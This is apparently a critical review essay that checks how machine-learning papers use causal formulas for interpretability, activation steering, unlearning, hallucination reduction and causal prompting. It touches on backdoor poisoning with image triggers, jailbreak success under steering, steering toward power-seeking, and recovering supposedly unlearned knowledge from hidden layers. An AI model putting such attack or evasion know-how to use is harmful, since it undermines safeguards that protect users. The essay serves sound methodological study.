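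To test this algorithm, a researcher chooses a map that converts a layer's activation vector into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the recorded variable. The researcher replaces those coordinates with their values from a run on another sentence, converts the vector back and runs the rest of the network. If the giver was named first in one sentence and second in the other, the network should now choose the other name. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

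The map is usually linear, in effect a rotation of the activation vector, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any invertible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs it. The theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can;
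- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- for every layer and every output, some activation leads to that output;
- the network has enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

The conditions on activations suggest why such a map exists. Because the activation determines the input, the map can compute the algorithm's variable from the activation alone. After the swap, it can return an activation that produces the output the algorithm requires. The map then implements the algorithm, so the network need not contain anything like it.

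The problem also appeared in experiments. Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps on language models with random weights, and the maps reached 100% accuracy even though the models could not perform the indirect-object task. They also tracked a 410-million-parameter model during training. The model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps, but their most flexible map was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

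That contrast is a reason to prefer linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say that they cannot formally justify this intuition. There is evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, and a linear map could miss it. The choice of map also affects conclusions about where information is stored. In a smaller network that checks whether pairs of vectors are equal, linear maps had much more trouble recovering the intermediate results in the third layer than in earlier ones. With a non-linear map, the difference between layers disappeared.

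Two simple checks exposed the empty matches. The first tried the map on an untrained network, where success shows that the match does not depend on anything the network learned. The second tested the map on sentences with names absent from its training data, where its accuracy was low. Both checks use ordinary interventions and need no observational formula.

### Recovering features

Researchers need a method for finding features in the activations before they can trace what those features do. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) calls a method identifiable if, with enough data, it provably recovers the true underlying factors, except for harmless differences such as their order and scale.

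Suppose that an activation vector is h = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂, where c₁ measures how positive a text is, c₂ how formal it is, and v₁ and v₂ are fixed directions. An autoencoder could learn c₁ and c₂. It could equally learn the mixtures

f₁ = c₁ + c₂, f₂ = c₁ − c₂

from which it can rebuild h just as well, since c₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/2 and c₂ = (f₁ − f₂)/2. A method that cannot rule out such mixtures recovers the features only up to an invertible linear map. Recovery up to permutation and rescaling is stronger. The features may come in any order and any units, but each corresponds to one concept.

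Sparse shift autoencoders are meant to achieve the stronger result by learning from differences between pairs of texts. For instance, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in three concepts out of five. The autoencoders are trained to find features that describe such differences with as few changes as possible. If two texts differ only in how positive they are, one unmixed feature changes (c₁) but two mixed features do (f₁ and f₂), so the method favours the unmixed features.

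Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues prove that this method works if activations are a linear function of the concepts, the directions of the varying concepts are linearly independent, and the pairs are diverse. In particular, no two concepts may always change together. If every pair that differed in positivity also differed in formality, the method could not separate them. Even with access to the weights, the researcher would still need texts in which one concept changes without the other.

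Ordinary sparse autoencoders have no such guarantee. Lin and Liu cite Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. If both autoencoders had found a single correct list of features, their features should have matched.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how well several kinds of autoencoder recover concepts known in advance. They generated sentences labeled for sentiment, subject area, tense and voice (active or passive), and ran them through two language models. Simple classifiers could predict all four concepts from the autoencoders' features almost perfectly, which suggests that the autoencoders recovered the concepts up to a linear map. But each concept was typically spread over several features, and the best classification required about ten.

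They then took the feature that correlated most strongly with each concept and set it to five times its usual maximum. According to classifiers on the model's final layer, the target concept increased as intended, but unrelated concepts changed too. The average ratio of the change in the target to the combined changes in the other concepts ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the autoencoder and model. Some of the side effects could be due to the extreme values, which may take the model off-distribution. Interactions between features do not seem to cause them, because raising two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects.

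Interventions showed that the features were not selective, although Mueller and colleagues had expected them to be because most correlated with only one concept. Researchers with full access can directly test what a proposed feature affects, but they cannot tell from access alone which features to look for.

### Counterfactuals about activations and about concepts

In a position paper, Joshi and colleagues argue that counterfactual claims about language models are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. One of their examples asks what a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" would have output if its layer 5 activation had been the one from the Colosseum prompt. Pearl's method answers such questions in three steps: infer the background conditions from what actually happened, change the variable, and recalculate the outcome under the same conditions. They argue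 that activation patching performs only the second step, because it lacks the structural model that the other two require.

In this example, however, the network is the structural model, and the experimenter already has the background conditions (the prompt and, if the model samples its tokens, the random numbers). The patched run therefore gives the counterfactual exactly.

The objection is much stronger when the counterfactual is about a concept. The question "Would the model have refused if it had not taken the request to be harmful?" doesn't specify any activations, so someone has to decide which change to which activations would count as removing that judgement. Several changes may qualify, just as there were several circuits for XOR, and they may give different answers. Running the model shows what each change does, but not which one matches the question.

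Claims of uniqueness don't fit well on Pearl's three levels. The grading scheme for the 186 claims puts "the circuit" on the counterfactual level, as if counterfactual evidence could establish that a circuit is unique. In the four-unit XOR network, every counterfactual about the hidden units is available, yet two different circuits reproduce the behaviour. Elsewhere in the paper, Joshi and colleagues treat uniqueness as a separate requirement.

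### Whether usefulness is enough

Some interpretability researchers would accept several explanations, provided the one they use works. Joshi and colleagues discuss a 2025 blog post in which Neel Nanda and colleagues propose judging methods by their results on proxy tasks, chosen so that success would help with a larger goal. Méloux and colleagues also consider this position reasonable, writing that an explanation meant for prediction or control may not need to be the only one.

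Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a proxy task is weak evidence about other situations unless it rules out explanations that would work on the proxy but fail elsewhere. They cite classifiers built on autoencoder features, which did well on familiar data but failed when the kind of input changed. A researcher who knows which explanations have not been ruled out can at least anticipate such failures.

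The XOR network shows that both sides are partly right. The circuit of p and q predicts the output as well as the circuit of u and v does, but deleting either one alone doesn't switch the behaviour off, because the other still works. A team that had checked only whether p and q could reproduce the behaviour would expect the deletion to succeed. Following the pragmatic advice properly would mean testing the deletion itself, which would reveal the problem without any theory of identifiability.

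The pragmatic position is stronger where a team can run such a test on the relevant inputs. Guarantees of uniqueness depend on assumptions, such as linearity, that may also fail in a new setting. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet checked whether their framework predicts failures in advance. Their answer is stronger for inputs that nobody can test beforehand, such as jailbreaks that do not exist yet. A safeguard that blocks one route to a harmful answer may pass every available test while leaving open a second route that the tests never used.

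## Checking papers that apply the formulas to activations

Several AI safety papers cite back-door adjustment, front-door adjustment or instrumental variables to justify a method that changes or trains a network's activations. The method often doesn't use the formula, so a mistake in the formula may leave the results intact. A reader can check this in four steps:

1. Find the cause, the outcome and any confounder, mediator or instrument in the causal graph, and work out what each one is in the real network or dataset.
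2. Ask whether the researchers could read or set each of them. If they could set the cause, they didn't need an observational formula.
3. Compare the formula with the standard one term by term, and check that the data define every probability in it.
4. Cross the formula out and see whether the algorithm or the reported numbers would change.

These mistakes have different consequences. A needless label changes neither the method nor its results. A wrong estimand means the method measures or optimises something other than the quantity the researchers name. A false conclusion is the worst, because it leads readers to believe something about the model that the experiments don't establish.

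### A front-door formula for activation steering

Activation steering controls a language model's behaviour by adding a vector δ to its residual stream. An existing method, BiPO, learns a dense vector, which changes all 4,096 coordinates of the stream. Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, also learn a mask that sets many of the vector's coordinates to zero. They justify steering with the graph X → H → Y, where X is the prompt, H the activation at the chosen layer and Y the output, and with this theorem:

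P(Y | do(H = h + δ)) = Σ_h′ P(Y | H = h + δ, X = x) P(H = h′ | X = x)

H is both the cause and the mediator here. In their proof, Doan and colleagues argue that H intercepts every directed path from the site of the intervention to the output, which is trivially true because that site is H. *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that hidden confounders are the reason for using front-door adjustment, but this graph has none, and the theorem's first condition rules them out. The researchers could also read and set H, since steering consists of setting it.

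The right-hand side simplifies to P(Y | H = h + δ, X = x). The sum's index h′ appears only in the second factor, so the first factor is the same in every term, and the probabilities P(H = h′ | X = x) add up to 1. For example, if the first factor is 0.7 and H has two possible values with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, the sum is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.7. Pearl's inner sum does not simplify this way, because its index x′ also appears in P(y | x′, m).

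The remaining term cannot be estimated from recorded activations. The theorem requires P(H = h | X) to be positive for all relevant values of h, but the paper's equation H = f_early(X) gives each prompt exactly one activation, so every other value has probability zero. Positivity fails because f_early is deterministic, yet the paper claims in its proof that positivity holds because f_early is deterministic and smooth.

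Whether the graph is right depends on what H stands for. Doan and colleagues define H as the vector at one token position but later call it the complete residual stream. Only the full set of vectors across positions intercepts every path to the output, because later layers also attend to other positions. In "The Colosseum is in", the vector at "in" might contain no information about the landmark at the chosen layer, and a later attention head could copy that information from the position of "Colosseum". The prompt would then affect the output without passing through H, which makes the prompt a confounder of H and Y.

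None of these mistakes affects the experiments. To estimate the effect, Doan and colleagues say to add δ to each recorded activation, run the remaining layers and average the results. Their training objective also compares the probability of a response with and without δ. Both intervene on the activations, although the paper claims that the theorem lets them compute the effect "without actually performing the intervention during training". Read most charitably, the theorem means that running the later layers on a changed activation gives the effect of the change, which is true of any fixed network and can be shown without front-door adjustment.

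### What the steering experiments support

Doan and colleagues had a language model grade how strongly replies showed each behaviour, on a scale from 1 to 4. For jailbreaks, they measured how often harmful requests succeeded. At the greatest steering strength, the results were:

| Behaviour | Dense vector | Sparse vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 2.94 | 2.86–2.87 |
| Hallucination | 3.84 | 3.73–3.77 |
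| Wealth-seeking | 3.98 | 3.96 |
| Successful jailbreaks | 0% | 1.7–2.3% |

Their main claim is that sparse steering keeps 97–100% of the dense method's effectiveness with 10–30% of the coordinates. Both figures are somewhat generous. The 10–30% is the target they set for training, but the resulting masks kept roughly 29–34% of the coordinates for power-seeking and wealth-seeking, and 43–45% for hallucination and jailbreaks.

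The 97–100% is a ratio of raw scores, and an unsteered model doesn't score zero. Dense steering at half strength gave a power-seeking score of 2.16 in one direction and 1.79 in the other, so the unsteered score was presumably about 2. Relative to that baseline, the sparse vectors kept a little over 90% of the effect. That is still a good result for a third of the coordinates, and the sparse vectors were better at suppressing wealth-seeking (1.12–1.14, against 1.40 for the dense vector). All these numbers come from real interventions and don't depend on the theorem.

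Doan and colleagues also make two weaker claims. The first is that the mask isolates the natural indirect effect of steering and suppresses the direct effect, by which they mean unwanted changes to other features. But a direct effect bypasses the mediator, and no path in their graph bypasses H. They therefore have the wrong estimand, and they don't measure either effect.

They also claim that the mask reveals which coordinates cause the behaviour. When they steered power-seeking at layer 15, a mask with 26.7% of the coordinates contained 94.3% of the change at layer 16. But the skip connection carries whatever is added at layer 15 straight to layer 16, so a vector confined to the masked coordinates would produce a large change in those coordinates at layer 16 even if the behaviour depended on others. A random set of the same size contained 51.2% of the change, which they call proportional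 to its size, although one would expect about 26.7%.

A better test would be to train a new vector for each of several random masks of the same size as the learned one. If many of these vectors steered the model as well as the original, the learned mask would be just one of many that work.

### A needless label in a defence against poisoned data

An attacker can poison a training set by adding a small pattern, called a trigger, to some of the images and changing their labels to "dog". A network trained on this set will classify any image with the trigger as a dog. Security researchers call this a backdoor attack, but the term is unrelated to back-door paths.

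*Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats the attack as a hidden common cause of the image and its label. This is more defensible than assuming a hidden confounder inside a fixed network, because the defenders have a dataset that somebody else assembled and don't know which images are poisoned. The paper gives the back-door formula but does not use it, because the attack cannot be observed. Even a list of the poisoned images would not make the formula usable, because it would need the labels of images that carry the trigger but were not poisoned, and there are no such images.

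A diagram of the method is labelled "Front-door Adjustment" and suggests that the mediator is the network's hidden vector. If so, the order of events is wrong. The dataset's labels existed before anyone trained the network, so its hidden vector can't have carried the image's effect on them.

Zhang and colleagues never calculate the front-door formula. They train one network for about five epochs (passes through the data), long enough to learn the trigger but not much else. They then train a second network, penalise it for sharing information with the first, and weight each image by

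loss of first network / (loss of first network + loss of second network)

A poisoned image with losses of 0.01 and 1 gets a weight of about 0.01, so it has almost no effect on the second network. A clean image with losses of 1 and 1 gets a weight of 0.5. Across six kinds of attack, the average attack success rate fell to around 1%, with almost no drop in accuracy on clean images. Measuring that success rate is an experiment, because it involves showing the network images with the trigger, so the formula could be removed without losing anything.

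A low success rate shows only that the network does not classify a turtle with a trigger as a dog. It does not show that the network classifies it as a turtle, which it would do if it had learned the effect of the image alone. Hu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Control through Causal Inference*, report that existing defences usually fail to recover the original labels of poisoned images.

In *Causality Based Front-Door Defense Against Backdoor Attack on Language Models*, Liu et al. (2024) remove parts of their defence and present the results as evidence that following the front-door formula matters. Such tests can show that a part helps, but not that it calculates the front-door quantity.

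### Instruments and unlearning methods with the wrong target

*Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2023) applies instrumental variables to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that fool a network. The treatment is the network's hidden features for the changed image, and the instrument is the difference between those features and the features of the original image. The outcome is a set of unobservable "causal features", so the paper uses the image's correct label instead.

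In the derivation, Kim and colleagues redefine the treatment so that each value of the instrument goes with exactly one value of the treatment. The instrument then cannot separate unconfounded variation in the treatment from confounded variation. The outcome is also a problem because it is the correct label, which changing the features does not affect. For example, a slightly altered picture of a cat still has the correct label "cat". The regression can only measure how well certain features predict the label.

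Kim and colleagues use the features to train more robust networks, and anyone can test those networks by attacking them. They choose instrumental variables because they cannot list every possible confounder, but that is not a good reason when they can compute and set the features themselves.

*OrthoFormer* has a subtler problem. It models each hidden state as w times the previous state plus noise and a hidden confounder, and uses the state k steps back as an instrument for the previous one. The confounder persists from step to step with strength ρ. The paper acknowledges that the instrument remains correlated with the confounder, by an amount that shrinks like ρ^k, so a longer lag seems safer. But the instrument's covariance with the previous state shrinks as well, and the estimate divides by it:

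estimate of w = Cov(h_t, h_{t−k}) / Cov(h_{t−1}, h_{t−k})

In this model, both covariances are sums of a term that decays like w^k and a term that decays like ρ^k. At long lags the slower-decaying term dominates, so the estimate approaches whichever of w and ρ is larger. If w is 0.5 and ρ is 0.8, the estimate approaches 0.8 with more data and longer lags. The method recovers w only if the confounder fades faster than the effect of the previous state.

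Machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data from a finished model, offers another example. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CaMU*, draw a causal graph of the data to forget, the remaining data, the network's hidden representation and its output. The graph has arrows in both directions between the two sets of data, so it isn't acyclic and the back-door criterion doesn't apply to it. One could read the double arrow as shorthand for content that the two sets share. The equations that lead from the graph to the training objective have the form

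P(Y | F) = Σ_E P(Y | F, E) P(E | F)

where F is the data to forget and E the representation. This is the law of total probability, which holds for any variables, whatever causes what.

Shen and colleagues correctly define success as behaving like a model retrained without the forgotten data, but their training objective doesn't match that definition. In their example, the forgotten image is a black cat and the remaining images include ginger and grey cats, so a retrained model would probably still recognise a black cat as a cat. Their method instead pairs the forgotten image with a "counterfactual", which is a remaining image with added random noise and a random label other than "cat". It then trains the network to give the black cat a representation similar to the counterfactual's and the same wrong label.

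Other terms in the objective preserve the network's performance on the remaining images, since removing one cat can make it worse on all cats. For a small network, researchers can test the method by retraining without the forgotten data and measuring how closely the method matches the result, which doesn't require the graph.

### Claims that information is gone

Shen and colleagues describe unlearning as removing the causal graph's arrows from the forgotten data to the representation and the output. This defines the method's goal, but only testing the trained model can show that the method achieved it.

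Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, ran such a test on unlearning methods for language models. At each layer, they trained a small decoder on part of the material to produce the supposedly forgotten answers from the hidden vectors, then tested it on the rest. One question was about the year of a celebrity's stag party, which was 2005. After unlearning, one model's output was 2004, but the decoder still recovered 2005 from layer 28. In another test, 75 steps of further training on a few of the forgotten examples restored much of the lost knowledge.

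They also prove that a model's hidden vector can contain information that its output doesn't reveal at all. If moving the vector in some direction raises the logits of all tokens equally, the output probabilities stay the same, however much information the position along that direction carries. They did not test the method by Shen and colleagues, which trains the hidden representation as well as the output, but concluding that the information is gone would require the same kind of evidence there.

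A paper can use causal language without overstating its results in this way. *Decouple to Forget* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's answer into separate facts, deletes the sensitive ones and trains the model to prefer an answer based on the rest. The paper calls the list of facts a mediator, but it describes its causal diagram as a "design lens" and says it does not claim that the mediator is causally identifiable. On a benchmark about fictitious authors, the method scored 0.89 for forgetting and 0.92 for retaining other knowledge. These scores do not depend on an identification formula.

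*Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) is also careful about scope. Its graph describes how text about a person comes to be written, which the paper notes is different from a language model's output distribution. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) defines the causal influence of an autoencoder feature as the change in the output distribution from setting the feature to a different value, so the definition requires no identification formula.

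### A hallucination method with an untested explanation

Models that process both images and text sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture. *Mitigating Modality Prior-Induced Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) attributes these errors to "modality priors", the assumptions stored in the model's weights. It treats these priors as a confounder M of the attention A and the output O, and derives the usual back-door formula, which sums over the values of M.

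In a fixed model, M has only one value. A constant can't make attention and output vary together, and with a single value the formula reduces to P(o | a), the unadjusted probability. The image does vary and does influence both, but the method deals with that by experiment. Zhou and colleagues run the model normally, run it again on the same image with altered attention weights (random ones worked best), and give each possible next token the score

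ℓ + γ(ℓ − ℓ′)

where ℓ and ℓ′ are its logits in the normal and altered runs and γ sets the strength of the correction. They never calculate the sum over M, so the back-door formula is a needless label. Their effect formula compares normal with altered attention while holding the image and the weights fixed, which is a sound comparison.

The conclusion that the method works by reducing the influence of the priors is less secure. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, one model's average accuracy rose from 83.7% to 88.8% in the easiest setting and from 76.0% to 80.4% in the hardest. But the baseline sampled its tokens randomly, while the equations for the new method pick the highest-scoring token, although the paper also reports direct sampling in all cases. If the new method did pick the top token, some of the gain could come from that.

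Later work makes this a serious possibility. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) calls similar methods' improvements on the same benchmark highly misleading. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines three methods that use the same kind of score but disturb the image, the prompt or the visual tokens instead of the attention weights. A useful correction should push the model away from "yes" more strongly when the object is absent. When a wrong "yes" was paired with a correct one, the method that adds noise to the image pushed harder against the wrong one 52.3% of the time, which is no better than chance. The other two methods did so 63.9% and 69.1% of the time, but whether the answer was a hallucination explained less than 3% of the variation in their corrections.

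When the models wrote captions, most of the improvement came from a cut-off that excludes unlikely tokens, which makes sampling more like always choosing the most probable token. Replacing the correction with random noise of similar size worked at least as well.

Bendre and colleagues did not test the attention method, and it may do something that the others don't. It beat the image-noise method in most of the comparisons by Zhou and colleagues, and it improved accuracy in models with different architectures. But on open-ended answers graded by GPT-4o, the overall score rose only from 84.7 to 85.0. One could test whether the altered attention matters by comparing the method with the unmodified model choosing its most probable token, and with a version that replaces ℓ − ℓ′ with random noise.

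## Checking formulas used to debias prompts and training

Researchers also use the formulas to correct biases that a whole model has learned from its training data. In causal prompting, they use a front-door formula to choose which of a model's sampled answers to accept. Other methods build a formula into a new network as a layer or a training objective. The checks from the previous section apply to both approaches, although experimenters can choose prompts freely but usually can't collect the training data again.

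### Causal prompting, step by step

*Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Planning with Commonsense Prompting* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2022) uses language models to break household tasks into steps. Its causal diagram has the model's pre-training knowledge as a hidden common cause of the task and the next step, and a prompt built from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, as the mediator.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Prompting*, use the model's own chain of thought as the mediator instead, meaning the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In their graph the prompt X leads to the chain of thought R, which leads to the answer A, and a hidden bias U affects both X and A. They state Pearl's formula correctly:

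P(A | do(X)) = Σ_r P(r | X) Σ_x′ P(A | r, x′) P(x′)

They estimate it as follows:

1. Put the question and a few worked examples in a prompt, and sample 40 chains of thought.
2. Turn each chain into a vector with a small encoder network, and sort the vectors into eight clusters.
3. Pick the chain nearest the centre of each cluster. The cluster's share of the 40 chains serves as P(r | X).
4. For each of the eight chains, find training questions on which the model made a similar mistake. Show the model those mistakes with corrections, and have it improve the chain and answer again, ten times.
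5. Weight each answer's share of the ten by the cluster's share, add up over the clusters, and accept the answer with the highest total.

In one test question, a merchant can buy jewellery for $5,000, expected to rise in value by 2.5%, or gadgets for $8,000, expected to rise by 1.2%. The jewellery gives the larger profit, $125. Self-consistency, a plain majority vote over 40 chains, gave $96 by 19 votes to 18. Causal prompting gave $125 a score of 0.755 and $96 a score of 0.173.

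The method beat plain voting on all seven datasets tested, but the models used (Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5) are now well behind newer ones.

### The effect of a prompt and the right answer

Pre-training can't confound the prompt and the answer here, because the researchers set the prompt and the model's weights never changed. In the merchant example, the effect of the prompt is that the model answered $96 in 19 of 40 runs. Any bad habit the model learned in pre-training is part of that effect.

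In *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2025) justify their version of the formula by saying that nobody can intervene on the prompt. They then contradict this by estimating the formula's first factor on the grounds that they can "fully control and specify" the prompt.

Even if a hidden confounder U exists, the chain of thought is a poor front-door mediator. The same biased model writes both the chain and the answer, so U can affect the chain too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this but ignore it to keep the graph simple. They argue that models often reason correctly at first and go wrong only in the last step. In the merchant example, though, the last step is in the chain. The model works out both profits correctly, then writes that the merchant should choose the option with the higher total value.

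The chain also has to intercept every path from the prompt to the answer, but it doesn't, because the model can read the prompt while it writes the answer. Zhang and colleagues cite findings that answers do not always follow from the chain. The mediator that Lu and colleagues use is more defensible on the first point, since its facts come from outside the model. But they put the task description in the prompt beside those facts, so the task can affect the plan directly.

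The inner sum causes a different problem. Taken literally, it holds the chain about the merchant fixed and averages the answer over all prompts, including those with unrelated questions. That average isn't useful, so Zhang and colleagues keep the question and change only the worked examples, choosing the most similar ones rather than a representative sample. In the smoking example, this would be like averaging over the smoking habits of the few people who most resemble one patient instead of the whole population's.

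More charitably, they may want the true relation between question and answer in the world, and treat the model's output as biased evidence about it. That is a sensible goal, but samples from the model can't identify that relation. If a model makes the same mistake every time, all eight clusters lead to the wrong answer, and so does any weighting of them. The information needed to correct the mistake has to come from elsewhere, which in this method means the corrected training examples. On this reading, the formula is a heuristic for weighting samples, and the argument for using it depends on whether it improves accuracy.

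### Later versions of the formula

*Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* adapts the method to questions that come with documents. Because the documents E may influence both the query Q and the chain C, it uses a conditional front-door formula, which makes the adjustment separately for each set of documents:

P(A | do(Q)) = Σ_e P(e) Σ_c P(c | Q, e) Σ_q′ P(A | c, q′, e) P(q′ | e)

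The paper then drops the sum over q′ on the grounds that the query is fixed. But that sum is the part that corrects for hidden confounding. Without it, the sum over chains adds up to P(A | Q, e), and the whole expression becomes

Σ_e P(A | Q, e) P(e)

This is back-door adjustment for the documents, and it does nothing about the model's internal bias.

The estimate departs further from the formula. The method picks the five entities in the documents most relevant to the query and makes five altered versions of the documents, each with four of those entities replaced. It reruns the model on each version and keeps the chains that resemble the original. It then sets P(A | c, q, e) to the share of those chains whose answer changed. If the answer "Marie" came up every time, its probability would be 1, but the method gives it 0. The idea behind this is reasonable, since an answer that never changes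 may come from the model's memory rather than from the documents. The procedure is also an experiment, because the researchers set the documents and rerun the model.

DeCoT, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the documents as an instrument for the chain of thought. According to *Unbiased Reasoning*, DeCoT estimates the chain's average effect on the answer and accepts a chain as logically correct if the effect is above zero. The exclusion assumption, that the documents affect the answer only through the chain, is doubtful because the model can take a name straight from the documents if they are still in the prompt when it answers. Estimating the chain's effect also doesn't require an instrument, because an experimenter can edit the chain, paste it back into the prompt and see what the model answers.

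The latest version, by Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought*, uses a classifier to choose between the standard and conditional formulas. Arithmetic problems get the first and questions that draw on documents get the second. It also replaces long chains with short sketches to save tokens. In the conditional case, Li and colleagues drop the sum over queries and also hold the documents fixed, which leaves

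Σ_r P(r | Q, e) P(A | r, Q, e) = P(A | Q, e)

This is the probability that the model gives the answer in an ordinary run, which a plain vote also estimates, so any gain over voting must come from how the method generates and groups its samples. The sampling also doesn't match the formula. The nine sketches come from nine temperature settings between 0 and 2, so the cluster shares don't estimate P(r | Q, e) for the model at any one setting.

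### Whether the gain is more than voting

Causal prompting generates 120 texts per question (40 chains and 80 revised answers), whereas the voting baseline generates 40. A fair test must give both methods the same amount of computation. Zhang and colleagues did this on Llama 3, with up to 100 votes for the baseline. The baseline levelled off and causal prompting stayed ahead, so extra sampling alone doesn't explain the gain.

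They also removed parts of the method one at a time. The table shows the percentage of questions Llama 3 answered correctly in school mathematics (GSM8K), competition algebra (MATH) and two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote over 40 chains | 82.4 | 56.6 | 52.7 | 41.4 |
| Revise 8 random chains, count equally | 84.5 | 56.7 | 56.4 | 47.1 |
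| Revise 8 cluster centres, count equally | 81.4 | 45.1 | 55.1 | 41.3 |
| Revise 8 cluster centres, weight by cluster size | 88.0 | 62.8 | 58.5 | 48.1 |

Revising a few randomly chosen chains gives 86% of the full gain over voting on MuSiQue and 64% on HotpotQA. Most of the gain on these datasets seems to come from revising chains with corrected examples as a guide. In mathematics, the clusters and their weights matter more.

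The drop in the third row, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that the front-door weights are needed, has a simpler explanation. Counting the cluster centres equally gives a cluster of one unusual chain as much weight as a cluster of fifteen, and weighting by size restores the proportions that a plain vote has from the start. Eight chains drawn at random and counted equally give an unbiased though noisy estimate of P(r | X), contrary to Zhang and colleagues' claim that using random chains destroys the estimate. A better control would be to skip the clustering, revise all 40 chains twice each, and take a plain vote over the 80 answers. Neither this paper nor its successors report this control.

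The merchant example suggests that clustering has an effect that the formula doesn't include. Clusters containing 33 of the 40 chains had a central chain that concluded $125, yet only 18 chains had voted for $125. If the vote and the clusters used the same 40 chains, at least 12 chains that answered $96 were in clusters whose central chain answered $125. So $125 would have won before any revision. The encoder had grouped chains that were worded alike but gave different answers, which helped in this case but could just as easily hurt in others.

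Using the method on every question considerably lowered accuracy on classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review. The corrected examples pair a wrong label with a right one, and Zhang and colleagues say this can lead the model to change correct answers. They therefore apply the method only when the vote is divided enough, and report results for the best cut-off on each dataset. It would be odd for a formula that removed bias to do harm when used on every question. There is some evidence that the method improves robustness. On sentiment questions altered to mislead the model, accuracy was 78.7%, compared with 73.5% for voting, though it was slightly lower than voting on the original questions.

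The evidence for the successors is weaker. In *Unbiased Reasoning*, Llama 3 averaged 36.3% over four datasets with voting, 40.6% with the full method, and 38.5% when the method used randomly chosen entities. None of the paper's ablations tests a plain vote over the same samples. Li and colleagues' comparison at equal token budgets includes only causal methods. Their voting baseline also looks too weak. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scores 30.8% on GSM8K, below the 38.1% from a single chain of thought. Zhang and colleagues got 82.4% from voting with the similar Llama 3 8B, which is also higher than the adaptive method's 79.7%.

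### Adjustment layers for confounded training data

The formulas are easier to justify for training data. Suppose a company wants to predict personality from video, and most of the white women in its clips happen to be agreeable. A network trained on the clips may learn to predict agreeableness from a face or a voice. Nobody can learn from the network's weights how the same people would have behaved if they had belonged to another group, or collect the data again with age, gender and race assigned at random.

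*Debiased Multimodal Personality Understanding through Dual Causal Intervention* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case with a back-door layer for recorded attributes and a front-door layer for hidden ones such as mood. Both layers use learned "dictionaries" of vectors.

Zhu and colleagues' estimand, the effect of the video on the trait, doesn't fit either of their datasets. One contains YouTube clips labelled with *apparent* personality, the impression that a person makes. Any prejudice viewers have acts through what they see in the clip, so it is part of the clip's effect and not a confounder. The other dataset has 839 videos of students, whose traits come from a questionnaire. Editing a video would not change a student's questionnaire answers, so the effect of the video on the trait is zero. Zhu and colleagues seem to want a prediction that doesn't depend on group membership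 and still works when the mix of people changes, which is a worthwhile aim but different from estimating P(y | do(x)).

The dictionary may represent more than the confounder. For images, each entry is the average vector of people with the same recorded race, gender and age. If the women in the data smile more than the men, the entries for women will also contain smiling, which may be a genuine sign of the trait. The dictionary for text has the same problem. It consists of words that some groups use much more often than others.

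The layer then has to average over groups. The back-door formula averages the predictions for each group c, with weights P(c). Zhu and colleagues use a common shortcut, the normalised weighted geometric mean, which averages the groups' vectors first and then makes one prediction. The two results can differ substantially. If the input to a logistic output is −2 for half of the population and 4 for the other half, the average prediction is 0.55, but the prediction at the average input is 0.73.

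A more basic problem is how the layer combines the video's vector x with the dictionary entries c_i:

output = x + γ Σ_i α_i c_i

If the weights α_i were the population shares P(c), the sum would be the same for every video, so adding it to the input would not adjust for anything. The layer's actual weights come from attention between the video and the dictionary, so they vary from video to video. They are therefore more like P(c | x), the weighting in the misleading raw comparison of kidney-stone treatments. Zhu and colleagues name P(c | x) as the source of the bias they want to remove.

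Since the groups are recorded, an analyst could instead train a network on each video together with the person's group, then average its predictions over all groups. Positivity would still be a problem, because the training data never pair a video of a young woman with the labels of an old man. The network would have to extrapolate to that combination.

The front-door layer does not meet the front-door criterion on the paper's own graph, because the hidden confounder affects both the input and the mediator. The layer also averages over other inputs x′ using attention weights that depend on the current input, whereas the formula requires the fixed weights P(x′).

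Removing both layers lowered accuracy, defined as one minus the average error, from 0.921 to 0.915 on the YouTube clips and from 0.929 to 0.909 on the student videos. The full network also had smaller gaps between groups than eight or nine other systems. On the clips, its average gap in predicted scores was 0.199, compared with 0.216 for the best competitor. But the results without the layers include only accuracy, and the fairness comparison is with networks of other designs, so we can't tell whether the layers reduced the gaps.

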